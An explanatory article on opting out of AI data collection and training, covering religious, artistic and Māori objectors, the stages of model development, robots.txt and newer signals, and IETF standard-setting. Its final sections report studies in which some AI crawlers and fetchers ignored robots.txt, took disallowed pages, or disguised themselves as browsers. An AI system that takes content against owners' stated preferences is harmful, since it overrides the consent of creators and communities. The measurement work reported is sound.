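# Opting out of AI data collection and training on religious, cultural and personal grounds

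## Who opts out, on what grounds, and the stages at which an opt-out can act

Opting out of AI data collection and training means stating that others may not collect one's data for AI, or may not use it to train AI models. The data may be a face, a voice, a drawing, a private letter or a body of inherited knowledge. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, train them on immense numbers of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), mostly without asking the people the examples come from. Some of those people object because of religious belief, to protect a craft and the income from it, for privacy, or to keep their people's control over its own language and traditions. They can opt out in ways ranging from adding a line to a file on a website to filing a lawsuit, and these methods differ greatly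 in what they achieve.

### Three objectors

In March 2011 Kaye Beach, a Christian in Oklahoma, applied to renew her driving licence. The state required a high-resolution photograph suitable for face recognition, and its computer system would not process an application without one, according to a case brief by Midpage, a legal research service. Beach believed that the measurements of her face would yield the "number of a man" in the Book of Revelation. She asked to use a low-resolution photograph instead, according to The Rutherford Institute, the civil liberties group that took up her case. She sued, won in the appeal court and lost in the Oklahoma Supreme Court in 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Beach v. Oklahoma Dept. of Pub. Safety* (2017), the judges found no evidence that the state had substantially burdened her religious practice. She had already renewed her licence at least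 twice under the new system.

By autumn 2022, users of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, had asked for pictures in the style of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski more than 93,000 times, according to the law firm Duane Morris. He and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. Harrison Dupré reports in the news site *Futurism* that by November the company had weakened the generator's ability to imitate particular artists, but that somebody later built a generator devoted to Rutkowski's style.

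The third objector is a people. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) describes Te Hiku Media as a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. According to Kukutai (2024), the tribes founded it to revive a language that the government had suppressed for decades. Its online platform carries interviews and livestreamed ceremonies, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. When an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings, Te Hiku's team saw an attempt at "indigenous data theft", as ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reported. Te Hiku does not object to AI as such, and has built its own speech recognition for Māori. Its leaders describe the taking of data as a continuation of colonisation, according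 to an account by the journalist Karen Hao that the Pulitzer Center published.

### Two kinds of minority

"Minority" can mean the few people who object to something, or a religious or ethnic community that is small within its country. Beach was one of the few who refuse a licence photograph, but as a Christian in the United States she did not belong to a small religion. Māori are an ethnic minority in New Zealand, but one cannot infer from this how many of them share Te Hiku's view.

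In practice the two groups overlap, because the people who write rules and choose default settings tend to have the majority's habits in mind. A requirement that is no burden to most people, such as facing a camera, can violate the practice of a small community, whose members then make up a good part of the few who refuse.

People who opt out may be only a small part of those who object, so a low count of opt-outs is easy to misread as general contentment. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports a crawl of 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, where only between 0.70% and 3.82% of sites, depending on the country, publish an opt-out from AI training. When Meta began training on the public posts of its European users in 2025, the privacy group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted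 Meta to use their data in this way and 27% had not heard of the plan, according to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) reports that another 66% actively did not want it. noyb campaigns against Meta, so the wording of its questions calls for some caution, but the gap between the opposition in the survey and the opt-out rates is too wide for wording alone to explain.

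A religious or ethnic community can lack standing to opt out as a group, because most legal means of doing so belong to individuals or to rightholders (copyright owners). A recorded ceremony may involve dozens of people, while the copyright in the recording may belong to a broadcaster with no connection to them. Such a community also has little data, so a single archive can be valuable to a company that wants to model the community's language.

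### How a model is made

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The numbers inside it that determine the output are its weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains training with a company that wants to predict its sales from its spending on advertising. The initial guess might be

sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000.

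A program compares the predictions with past sales, measures the average squared error and adjusts the two numbers to reduce it, arriving perhaps at

sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500.

The past records correspond to the training corpus, and the numbers 50 and 7,500 correspond to the weights. The formula has no entry for a particular month that someone could delete, but each month's record slightly affected both numbers. Removing one month's influence would mean fitting the formula again without its record.

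Neural networks, the models behind current AI, work on the same principle with billions of weights, which start as random numbers. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Given the words "there are few" from a sentence in *Pride and Prejudice*, the training program checks how probable the model made the next word, "people", and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. It does the same for each following word and for an enormous number of other texts. Many image generators learn from captioned pictures to which developers have added random noise. The model learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed, and can eventually produce a new picture from pure noise and a caption. If captions include an artist's name, the model can learn to associate that name with a style of painting. Large models also store some examples closely enough to reproduce them, which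 researchers call memorisation.

### Five stages

Accounts of AI development divide it into different stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six, from data collection to updates after release. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* describes the five used by an EU taskforce on ChatGPT, the last of which is further training on what users type. The useful stages for an objector are those at which there is something different left to stop: data capture, assembly of the corpus, training, release and use.

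**Capture** is the first recording of data about a person or work, such as a photograph, a scan, a voice recording or a download. Refusal is most complete at this stage because it leaves nothing to use later. Miller (2026) writes in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* that American air travellers can decline the face scan at airport security, almost certainly without serious consequences. Beach could decline too, but only by giving up the licence. Refusing also depends on knowing that a capture is under way. An illustrator, unlike a traveller facing a camera, does not see the crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them.

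During **assembly**, developers clean and filter the material and remove duplicates. They can drop an objector's data if they can find it, but copies make that hard. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, argues that no one can opt out the copies of a work that others have made and passed on. A shorter version on *Don't Steal This Blog* uses his own music as the example. He has published recordings on platforms including MySpace, SoundCloud, Facebook and Spotify, and sheet music through two publishers, and various groups have recorded his pieces.

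Once **training** begins, the data starts to shape the model's weights, which makes a later objection less effective. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) told Facebook and Instagram users that an objection covers only future training, because current technology could not remove the influence of data already used. Researchers in machine unlearning are trying to remove that influence without retraining from the start. Developers also train some models on the output of earlier ones. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) that after a generation or two nobody can trace the people whose work made that output possible.

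At **release**, the developer either keeps the weights and sells access, or publishes them for anyone to download. A developer that keeps the weights can later withdraw or replace the model. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone can train them further on any data, including the pictures of an artist who has objected. The developers of the language model *EngGPT2* (2026) invite people who find their copyrighted data in it to send an email, and promise to leave the data out of future versions, but this does not change the version people already have.

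In the **use** stage, people send requests to the finished model. A company can block requests that name an artist or, as Hutiri and colleagues propose in a case study on music, check each request against conditions set by rightholders. Objections can work quickly here when enough people make them. In July 2026 Meta launched an image tool that let anyone generate pictures from the photographs on public Instagram accounts, and removed the feature three days later after users protested (PPC Land, 2026). Use also leads back to capture, because Meta trains on people's conversations with its chatbot. HmbBfDI notes that users have no way to object to that.

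How late an opt-out can come and still help depends on the reason for it. Beach objected to having her body measured, so no later remedy could have satisfied her. Rutkowski feared that imitations would bury his own pictures online, and blocking people from using a model to imitate his work would ease part of that fear even if the model's weights stayed the same.

### Who decides, and with what force

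An opt-out rule lets others use a person's data unless the person objects, while an opt-in rule requires the person's agreement first. The two rules would give the same result if everyone knew of the choice and made it, but few people do. On the platforms Lawenda studied, an opt-out that the vendor switched on in advance appeared on 60% to 95% of the vendor's sites, while one that owners had to switch on themselves appeared on at most 2.1%. Most defaults, however, allow AI training. PPC Land cites a May 2026 Surfshark study in which eight of the ten most popular social media platforms had consent to AI training switched on from the start.

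The main argument for opt-out is scale. The investment firm a16z, arguing against compulsory licences, told the U.S. Copyright Office that it is essentially impossible to identify the rightholders for much of the text on millions of websites. An opt-in rule would face the same problem. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, thought an opt-out could help a broader range of developers work in the open. Rightholders' organisations answered that copyright already requires permission, and that an opt-out puts the work on the people least able to do it, since only those who make the copies know what they are copying. Much of the disagreement is about whether silence can count as permission. The noyb figures are evidence that it cannot, at least for Meta, because people who have not heard of a plan have not agreed to it.

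Opt-in can also carry conditions. The broadcaster RNZ lets Te Hiku use its Māori recordings only if they have already aired without restrictions, nobody profits from the access, and nobody reuses them beyond what the parties agreed.

For some data, no single person can decide whether it is used. HmbBfDI explains that a Facebook user's objection does not cover photographs of that user on a friend's account, so the friend also has to object or delete them. Languages and traditional songs raise the same problem for whole communities. A translation company approached Māori speakers one by one, and each speaker who agreed would have weakened the position of all the others. But a collective refusal can bind a member who would have said yes.

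Objections also differ in legal force. Rutkowski made a request, which Stability AI was free to ignore, and Duane Morris thought a copyright claim over the imitations would be a stretch. Meta's European users have a right to object under Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. EU copyright law lets rightholders opt their works out of automated analysis, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs. Indigenous communities often have less legal protection. Running Wolf, who works on AI for Native American languages, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that a Native American tribe's authority ends at its borders and that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for data or give them access to it.

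Most of these methods don't require objectors to give a reason. Meta's form has an optional text field, and a website's opt-out looks the same whether its owner acted for religious or commercial reasons. Objectors therefore don't have to disclose a belief or prove it sincere, but a religious objection carries no more weight than a commercial one. The reason does matter in religious accommodation at work. American employers must reasonably accommodate a worker's religious beliefs unless this would impose undue hardship, and the National Law Review describes a jury award of nearly $600,000 to an evangelical Christian who had objected to his employer's hand scanner. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) reports that some workers now ask on religious grounds not to have to use AI at all. Where the reason matters, objectors have to justify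 it to someone else, which Beach could not do.

The value of an opt-out method depends on whether the objector can use it, whether anyone must obey it, and whether it changes the model.

Some people have difficulty using the opt-outs available to them. The National Writers Union told the Copyright Office that technical flags can be inaccessible to people who are unfamiliar with digital tools or have certain impairments. An artist who posts on someone else's platform cannot edit that platform's files. People without a Meta account can object to the company's AI training, but they have to fill in a more detailed form and supply supporting documents. Compliance has to be checked in practice as well as in law, because a duty to honor opt-outs may change little if nobody can monitor it.

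Testing whether an opt-out changes the model means checking both whether the objector's data is absent and whether the model can still do what the objector feared. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a filtered subset of two billion captioned images, so removing one illustrator's pictures would hardly affect its general ability, though it might well affect how closely it can imitate that illustrator. Te Hiku has kept its recordings from the large companies. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*, an *IEEE Spectrum* article reposted by Pam (2026), reports that ChatGPT nevertheless answers questions in fluent Māori, in the standard form that schools teach.

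## robots.txt and other opt-out signals on websites

The easiest way to opt out is to put a signal on a website, where a crawler can read it before copying anything else. In each of the five countries that Lawenda studied, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on lines in a text file called robots.txt. Site owners used these files long before AI developers began to crawl the web, at first to keep crawlers from overloading their servers.

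### How robots.txt works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the rules for these files in 2022 as the Robots Exclusion Protocol, or RFC 9309. The owner places a plain text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site, so that every crawler knows where to look. The file consists of groups. A group opens with one or more lines that name crawlers, and the lines below list the parts of the site that those crawlers may or may not fetch. A short file might look like this:

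```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: ai-train=no
Allow: /
Disallow: /members/
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI. CCBot collects web pages for Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose archive is often used to train AI. A crawler that follows the protocol downloads robots.txt before it fetches any page and looks for a group of rules under its own name. The first line of the file names GPTBot. Since every path on the site begins with a slash, "Disallow: /" covers all of them, and GPTBot fetches no pages.

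The file doesn't name Googlebot, the crawler for Google's search engine, so Googlebot follows the group with the asterisk, which applies to every crawler not named in the file. For the page /gallery/dance.html, only "Allow: /" matches, so Googlebot may fetch it. For /members/list.html, both rules match, and the longer one, "Disallow: /members/", takes precedence. A crawler may fetch any page that no rule matches, which makes robots.txt an opt-out system in the strict sense.

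Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced the Content-Signal line in 2025. Unlike a Disallow line, which covers fetching, it covers what happens to a page afterwards. In the example, the owner lets Googlebot copy the gallery for the search engine but asks that nobody train AI on it. Owners can set separate values for search, AI answers and training. Software that does not recognise the line skips it.

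These signals don't physically stop a crawler, and even if every crawler complied, a site owner could block by name only the ones they knew about. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 that AI companies use. OpenAI alone has three: one for training data, one for its search engine, and one, ChatGPT-User, that fetches a page when somebody's question calls for it. The example file does not name ChatGPT-User, so that crawler can still read the gallery. Lawenda found that among sites that block AI crawlers by name, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) name the crawlers of only one company.

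Googlebot gathers pages for both search and AI, so blocking it also removes a site from Google's search results. Google therefore recognises a separate name in robots.txt, Google-Extended, which belongs to no actual crawler. Site owners who disallow it opt out of training but stay in search. Apple has a similar arrangement.

### Signals outside robots.txt

A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the standards body for web pages, designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) for the EU's rights reservation, which lets copyright holders opt out of text and data mining. According to W3C's *Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group*, the server can send the signal in a header with each page, the page's author can put it in the page's metadata, or the owner can list it in a file on the server.

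In TDMRep, the setting "tdm-reservation=1" reserves the owner's text and data mining rights. The owner can add a second setting, "tdm-policy", that links to the terms for getting permission. Under a decision in W3C's *Minutes, September 7th, 2021* (2021), a developer who finds the reservation without a policy should assume there is no way to get permission. The policy setting would suit a community that grants access under conditions, because a Disallow line in robots.txt cannot express "ask us first". Very few sites use TDMRep. Lawenda found TDMRep files with an opt-out on 1 to 173 domains per country.

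DeviantArt, a site where artists post their work, proposed the noai and noimageai tags. A page's author adds one line to its HTML code:

```
<meta name="robots" content="noai, noimageai">
```

When Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024, they found noai on 17 of them and noimageai on 16.

The company Spawning introduced ai.txt, which differs from robots.txt mainly in its timing. Many image datasets contain only links, and developers download the pictures when they need them, sometimes long after someone collected the links. Developers are supposed to consult ai.txt when they download, so an illustrator who objects only after a dataset has listed her pictures could still keep them out of the next model, provided the developer's download software checks for the file.

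Each additional opt-out format adds work for website owners, who have to maintain several signals if they want to reach every AI developer. It also adds work for developers, who have little reason to write software for a format that only 17 of the top 10,000 sites use.

### The search for a common standard

In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's long-term design, brought AI companies, publishers and civil society groups together in Washington. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records participants' complaints that publishers had to ask each AI company separately how to opt out, and then watch for new companies and changed policies. One participant remarked that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to write a common vocabulary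 and a method of attaching it to web content. The group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, excludes technical enforcement, registries of preferences and auditing of AI training.

The group planned to finish by August 2025. In September it issued a last call, the final round of comments before a document moves on for approval, but did not reach consensus. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains why. Several participants argued that AI is a technique rather than a purpose, so a preference about AI is like a preference about whether programmers may use Python. Search engines use AI at almost every step, so a publisher who refused AI in general might unintentionally disappear from search. The IETF moved the deadline to August 2026.

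In November 2025, the IETF group debated a catch-all category, "automated processing", that would matter to people who object to any machine use of their material. Supporters wanted site owners to be able to refuse uses that nobody had thought of yet. Opponents replied that a general refusal would also cover screen readers, captions and text-to-speech, which disabled readers depend on. According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated record of the meetings, the group found no consensus, and the chairs expected the category to be removed from the draft. The next version, from December, had only two categories, search and the production of foundation models (large general-purpose models).

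In April 2026 the IETF's AIPREF group met for three days and argued over what counts as training. A poll of the room showed a strong preference for a broad definition that covered AI models in general (IETF, *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Some participants feared that a narrow definition would let a developer train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate content. The 19 August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) nevertheless limited training to models that generate synthetic content. The September draft added a third category, "AI Use", for feeding a page into a generative model when the user has not supplied the page directly. Both drafts open with a warning that the text does not reflect the group's consensus, and the vocabulary was still a working draft when the August deadline passed.

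Under the September version an owner could write

```
train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

to refuse training and AI answers but stay in search. A developer's software then assigns each category one of three values, allowed, disallowed or unknown. The draft takes no position on how to treat "unknown", so it does not settle the choice between opt-in and opt-out. If several statements about the same file conflict, a refusal prevails. Small differences matter here, because software that follows the draft ignores any label it does not know. Cloudflare's label for training is "ai-train" and the draft's is "train-ai".

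The wording would do little for someone who objects, as Kaye Beach did, to having their face measured. "AI Training" leaves out models that only classify, rank or score, so a company could train a face recognition system on photographs from a site that had disallowed training without going against the stated preference. Permission for search also overrides a refusal of training if the resulting models are used only in the search application. An owner who rejects all machine learning would therefore have to disallow search as well.

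While the working group debated, the AI companies settled on a simpler signal. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an October 2026 draft by Kelley of Anthropic, proposes that site owners write an ordinary robots.txt group in which the User-agent line carries a token for a purpose, such as "no AI training", instead of a crawler's name. This needs no new syntax, and one robots.txt group can cover many companies. The draft is an individual proposal, separate from the working group's own vocabulary. According to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced in the last week of October that they planned to support the token.

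If the four companies carry out their plans, site owners will no longer need to know all the companies' crawlers. But *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that the companies are handling the token differently. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, the use of web pages as source material when the Gemini model answers a question. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an opt-out from its AI, and owners who rely on them will lose their opt-out unless they switch. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that the token also doesn't control whether crawlers may fetch a page, so people who object to the copying itself still have to block each crawler.

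### Who sets the signals

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) audited three training corpora. According to Lawenda's summary, it found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, against 3.4% of a random sample of domains in the corpora. At that time, it was mainly large, professionally managed sites that restricted crawlers. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a set of consistently popular sites between 2022 and 2024. Restrictions surged in the autumn of 2023, shortly after OpenAI announced its crawlers' names, and the most popular sites added restrictions sooner.

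Lawenda instead examined who had written each opt-out. In October 2026 he visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded for the five countries. From each he collected robots.txt, the headers and tags of the home page, and any TDMRep or ai.txt file. He then compared the files with the templates of web platforms and hosting companies, and looked for identical files on different sites. For 299 of 300 sites, a blind check agreed with him on whether the site opted out, although a language model did the checking.

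Lawenda counted 45,837 opt-outs among 3,445,751 reachable sites, proportionally fewest in Germany and most in the Czech Republic. Vendors' default settings produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, contributes most to the Czech figure. By default, it adds a line to a shop's robots.txt that allows search engines to use the content but does not allow AI developers to train on it. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet introduced the line in a single release between August and September 2026. Without the largest template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Lawenda could measure the reach of a default at only two shop platforms. Shoptet's line appears on 60% to 67% of its Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops, and a block of AI crawlers appears on 95% of the Polish shops that use IdoSell. Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt,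 which customers have to switch on, appears on at most 2.1% of the sites it serves in any of the countries. The optional setting at Squarespace, a website builder, appears on 0.19% of its sites.

Lawenda calls an opt-out that a platform sets for its users delegated consent. It protects a shopkeeper who has never heard of robots.txt, but it also makes opt-outs weaker evidence of what people want than they seem, since most Czech opt-outs reflect one company's choice of default. Files that owners wrote themselves are rarer still. After Lawenda removed trivial differences between files, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had a unique one. A default can also go against a community's wishes. Lawenda notes that a few platforms' settings affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains available for training, and speakers who want good AI in a small language have no say in those settings.

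Lawenda's lists also undercount opt-outs. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely appears in its records or in lists derived from them. To measure the gap, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the official register of Slovak domains. Of the sites he could reach, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs. Even if the other countries' lists missed the same share, no country's rate would rise much above 6%.

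Among artists, objections are far more common than opt-outs. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, two thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. More than 97% wanted a mechanism to keep AI crawlers off their sites, and over nine in ten said they were very likely to adopt one. Yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Only 38 both knew of it and had a personal website. Of these, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine said they had no control over the file. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, and many respondents already used Glaze, a program that alters pictures to hinder imitation, so the sample probably leans towards artists already worried about AI. This may inflate the demand for a blocking mechanism, but it also makes their unfamiliarity with robots.txt more striking.

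The same team examined 1,182 artists' websites, which they found through two American professional associations. More than 78% used one of eight hosting services, and only the paid version of one of these, Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly. None of those customers had done so, and the researchers found the editing page confusing. Squarespace offers a single switch against AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned on. The switch only adds lines to robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore, although the company tells users that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models". Carbonmade, a smaller host for portfolios, disallowed GPTBot and CCBot for every customer.

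### The signal belongs to the site

A robots.txt file applies only to the site it belongs to, so it helps artists with their own websites more than people whose image or traditions appear on someone else's. Suppose a village's elders do not want outsiders to record a ceremony, but a visitor posts a photograph and description of it on a travel site. The village council can block every AI crawler on its own website, but that does not affect the photograph on the travel site.

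The visitor hears of the elders' objection and wants to help. As the photographer, the visitor probably owns the copyright, but cannot edit the travel site's robots.txt. The visitor can delete the post, but can keep it online with an opt-out only if the site offers that setting. According to Nottingham and Krishnan, participants in the 2024 workshop saw this as a general defect of robots.txt, since the administrator of a platform with many contributors may not let them express their preferences fully, or at all.

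That leaves the operator of the travel site, who could add a rule such as

```
Disallow: /photos/48213.jpg
```

to the group for each AI crawler. The operator would have to do the same for the thumbnail and for the page with the description. If the site serves its pictures from a separate address, such as images.example.com, the rule has to go into the robots.txt there. For one photograph this is a few minutes' work, but a site with millions of pictures could not handle many such requests by hand. The operator also has a reason to refuse, since a travel site depends on people finding it through search engines and, increasingly, AI assistants.

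Meanwhile, a blogger may have copied the picture. The blog has its own robots.txt, and the travel site's rule does not apply there. Metadata inside the image file could carry the opt-out to the blog, unless the blog's software strips it out, as many programs do. The elders would have to find every copy and approach the operator of each site, and they would have no claim on any crawler that had already visited.

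Suppose instead that the travel site already blocks all AI crawlers, perhaps because its hosting company does so by default. The photograph is then protected for now, but for reasons unrelated to the village, and the operator can lift the block at any time without telling anyone. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them after their owners had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. One was Stack Overflow, where volunteers write the questions and answers. When AI companies will pay for access to a site, the operator is the one who can sell it, even if other people wrote the text or appear in the pictures.

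In principle, the IETF's vocabulary would let the village's refusal override the travel site's permission, because Keller and Thomson allow different parties to state preferences about the same file and include a rule for resolving conflicts. But the village has nowhere to record its refusal. Keller and Thomson write that a preference in robots.txt implies only that a server is its source, and registries, where someone outside the site could record an objection, are outside the working group's charter.

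Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, is in a much stronger position because it publishes interviews and ceremonies on its own platform. It controls the platform's robots.txt, and no host can sell access without its consent. It still has to rely on its audience not to upload the recordings to a site with different rules.

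## Whether crawlers obey the signals, and what happens to copies already taken

A robots.txt file is a request, even when the site's owner has full control over the file. Not all crawlers follow it, and a rule added today does not affect copies already made.

### Three kinds of automated visitor

Anthropic, like OpenAI, divides its programs by purpose. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a survey of startups' websites, classes GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and CCBot as training crawlers. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot and Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot are search crawlers, which build the index that an assistant searches. ChatGPT-User and Claude-User are fetchers, which retrieve pages in response to a user's question.

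Training crawlers are the main concern for an illustrator who fears imitation. A community that does not want strangers to read about a ceremony has just as much reason to worry about fetchers, because an assistant can summarise a page about it for anyone who asks, even if no model trains on that page.

The kinds of crawler are not always separate. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI's documentation states that the company may use a single crawl for both training and search if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) attributes 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to training and more than 36% to crawlers with mixed purposes. Many statistics about "AI bots" ignoring robots.txt combine all the kinds, although the companies make different promises for each.

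### What training and search crawlers did on one site

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 40 days of traffic to 36 websites run by their university, Duke. The logs held 3.9 million requests and included 130 bots (automated visitors) that gave a name. To test compliance, the researchers changed the robots.txt of one busy site every two weeks. The original file allowed almost everything. They then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to stay within a single directory, and finally to stay off the whole site. At the university's request, they exempted eight bots, mostly run by search engines, from the last two versions.

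Each bot received a score between 0 and 1. Under the waiting rule, the score was the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Under the full ban, it was the share of the bot's requests that went to robots.txt itself, the only file it was still allowed to fetch. A bot that fetched robots.txt once and then fetched nine pages would score 0.1.

The average score fell from 0.62 for the waiting rule to 0.31 for the single directory and 0.26 for the full ban, and Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules become stricter. This holds for the average, which includes search engines, link-preview tools and headless browsers (browsers without a window, which scrapers often use). It does not hold for several of the AI companies' own bots:

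| Bot | Kind | 30-second wait | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | training | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | training | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | training | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | search | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Applebot (Apple) | search | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | search | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
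| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | fetcher | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

GPTBot and ClaudeBot stayed away completely when robots.txt disallowed everything. Bytespider did not, and Liu and colleagues had also found that it read robots.txt and ignored it. ByteDance had never promised to comply. Applebot is harder to explain, because Apple does promise compliance. None of its scores differed significantly from its behaviour under the original file, so even its 0.84 for waiting between requests probably reflects its usual pace. Applebot also sent far more requests than the other AI search crawlers, which lowered their joint score for the full ban to 0.35 even though Amazonbot complied perfectly. The results for each company are therefore more useful to a site owner than the category averages.

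Some crawlers that appear to ignore robots.txt may just be slow to notice changes to it. Google's standard, which many other operators follow, is to reread the file every 24 hours. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of the AI search crawlers and AI assistants checked it again within a week. In a two-week test, such a bot can appear to break the rules when it is following an old version of them. Other bots had no version to follow, since 15 of the 47 in each of the two strictest tests never requested the file.

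### Fetchers and the user's request

OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person requests the pages it fetches. Perplexity says that its fetcher generally ignores the file for the same reason, and Google took this view of its own fetchers in March 2026. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. OpenAI used to promise the same for ChatGPT-User but, according to PPC Land, removed the promise from its documentation on 9 December 2025.

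The companies' argument is strongest when a user pastes in a link and asks for a summary, because the fetcher is then doing much the same job as a browser. It is weaker when the user asks a general question and the assistant chooses the page, because the user may never have heard of the site. It also doesn't address the objection of someone who is happy for people to read a text but not for machines to process it.

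Between September and November 2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested the fetchers that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to software developers. Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt before 99.9% of its page requests. The other two never requested it. xAI's fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, so a site owner cannot name it in robots.txt or easily spot it in the server's log.

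ChatGPT-User did not always obey robots.txt, even while OpenAI still promised that it would. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, set up a website in March 2025 that admitted ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory, and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. According to the log, the fetcher read robots.txt and then took the forbidden page within the same second. In the Duke test from the same spring, ChatGPT-User complied perfectly with a full ban but scored only 0.13 for a partial one. It may have recognised a ban on a whole site but not a rule about part of it, although neither study tested that explanation directly. If so, a site with one sensitive section could not rely on robots.txt to protect that section alone.

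The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), which covers the first half of the year. TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it benefits if scraping looks uncontrolled. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* (2026), TollBit found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites. Where a European site's robots.txt named ChatGPT-User, the bot fetched forbidden pages anyway in nearly half of cases, and the proportions for Bytespider and Youbot were similar.

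TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator ever promised to comply. The count also depends on which bots site owners name in their rules, because a bot that few sites disallow has few chances to break a rule. Only 9% of the European sites in TollBit's sample disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. The sample included 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026). The median European site had its rules ignored nearly three times as often as the median North American one, but a researcher at INMA, a news media association, told Digiday that the mix of TollBit's customers might explain its findings. Cloudflare and DataDome, a company that sells bot blocking, did not see the same regional gap in bot traffic in their own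 data.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier level, and Digiday gives 30% for the last quarter. The share can rise even if no bot changes its behaviour, because each new Disallow line turns previously permitted requests into bypasses.

### Blocking by a network provider

Website owners can block bots instead of relying on them to obey the signals. For a website that uses Cloudflare, the company's servers receive each request before it reaches the site. If the owner has blocked that kind of bot, the servers return an error message instead of the page.

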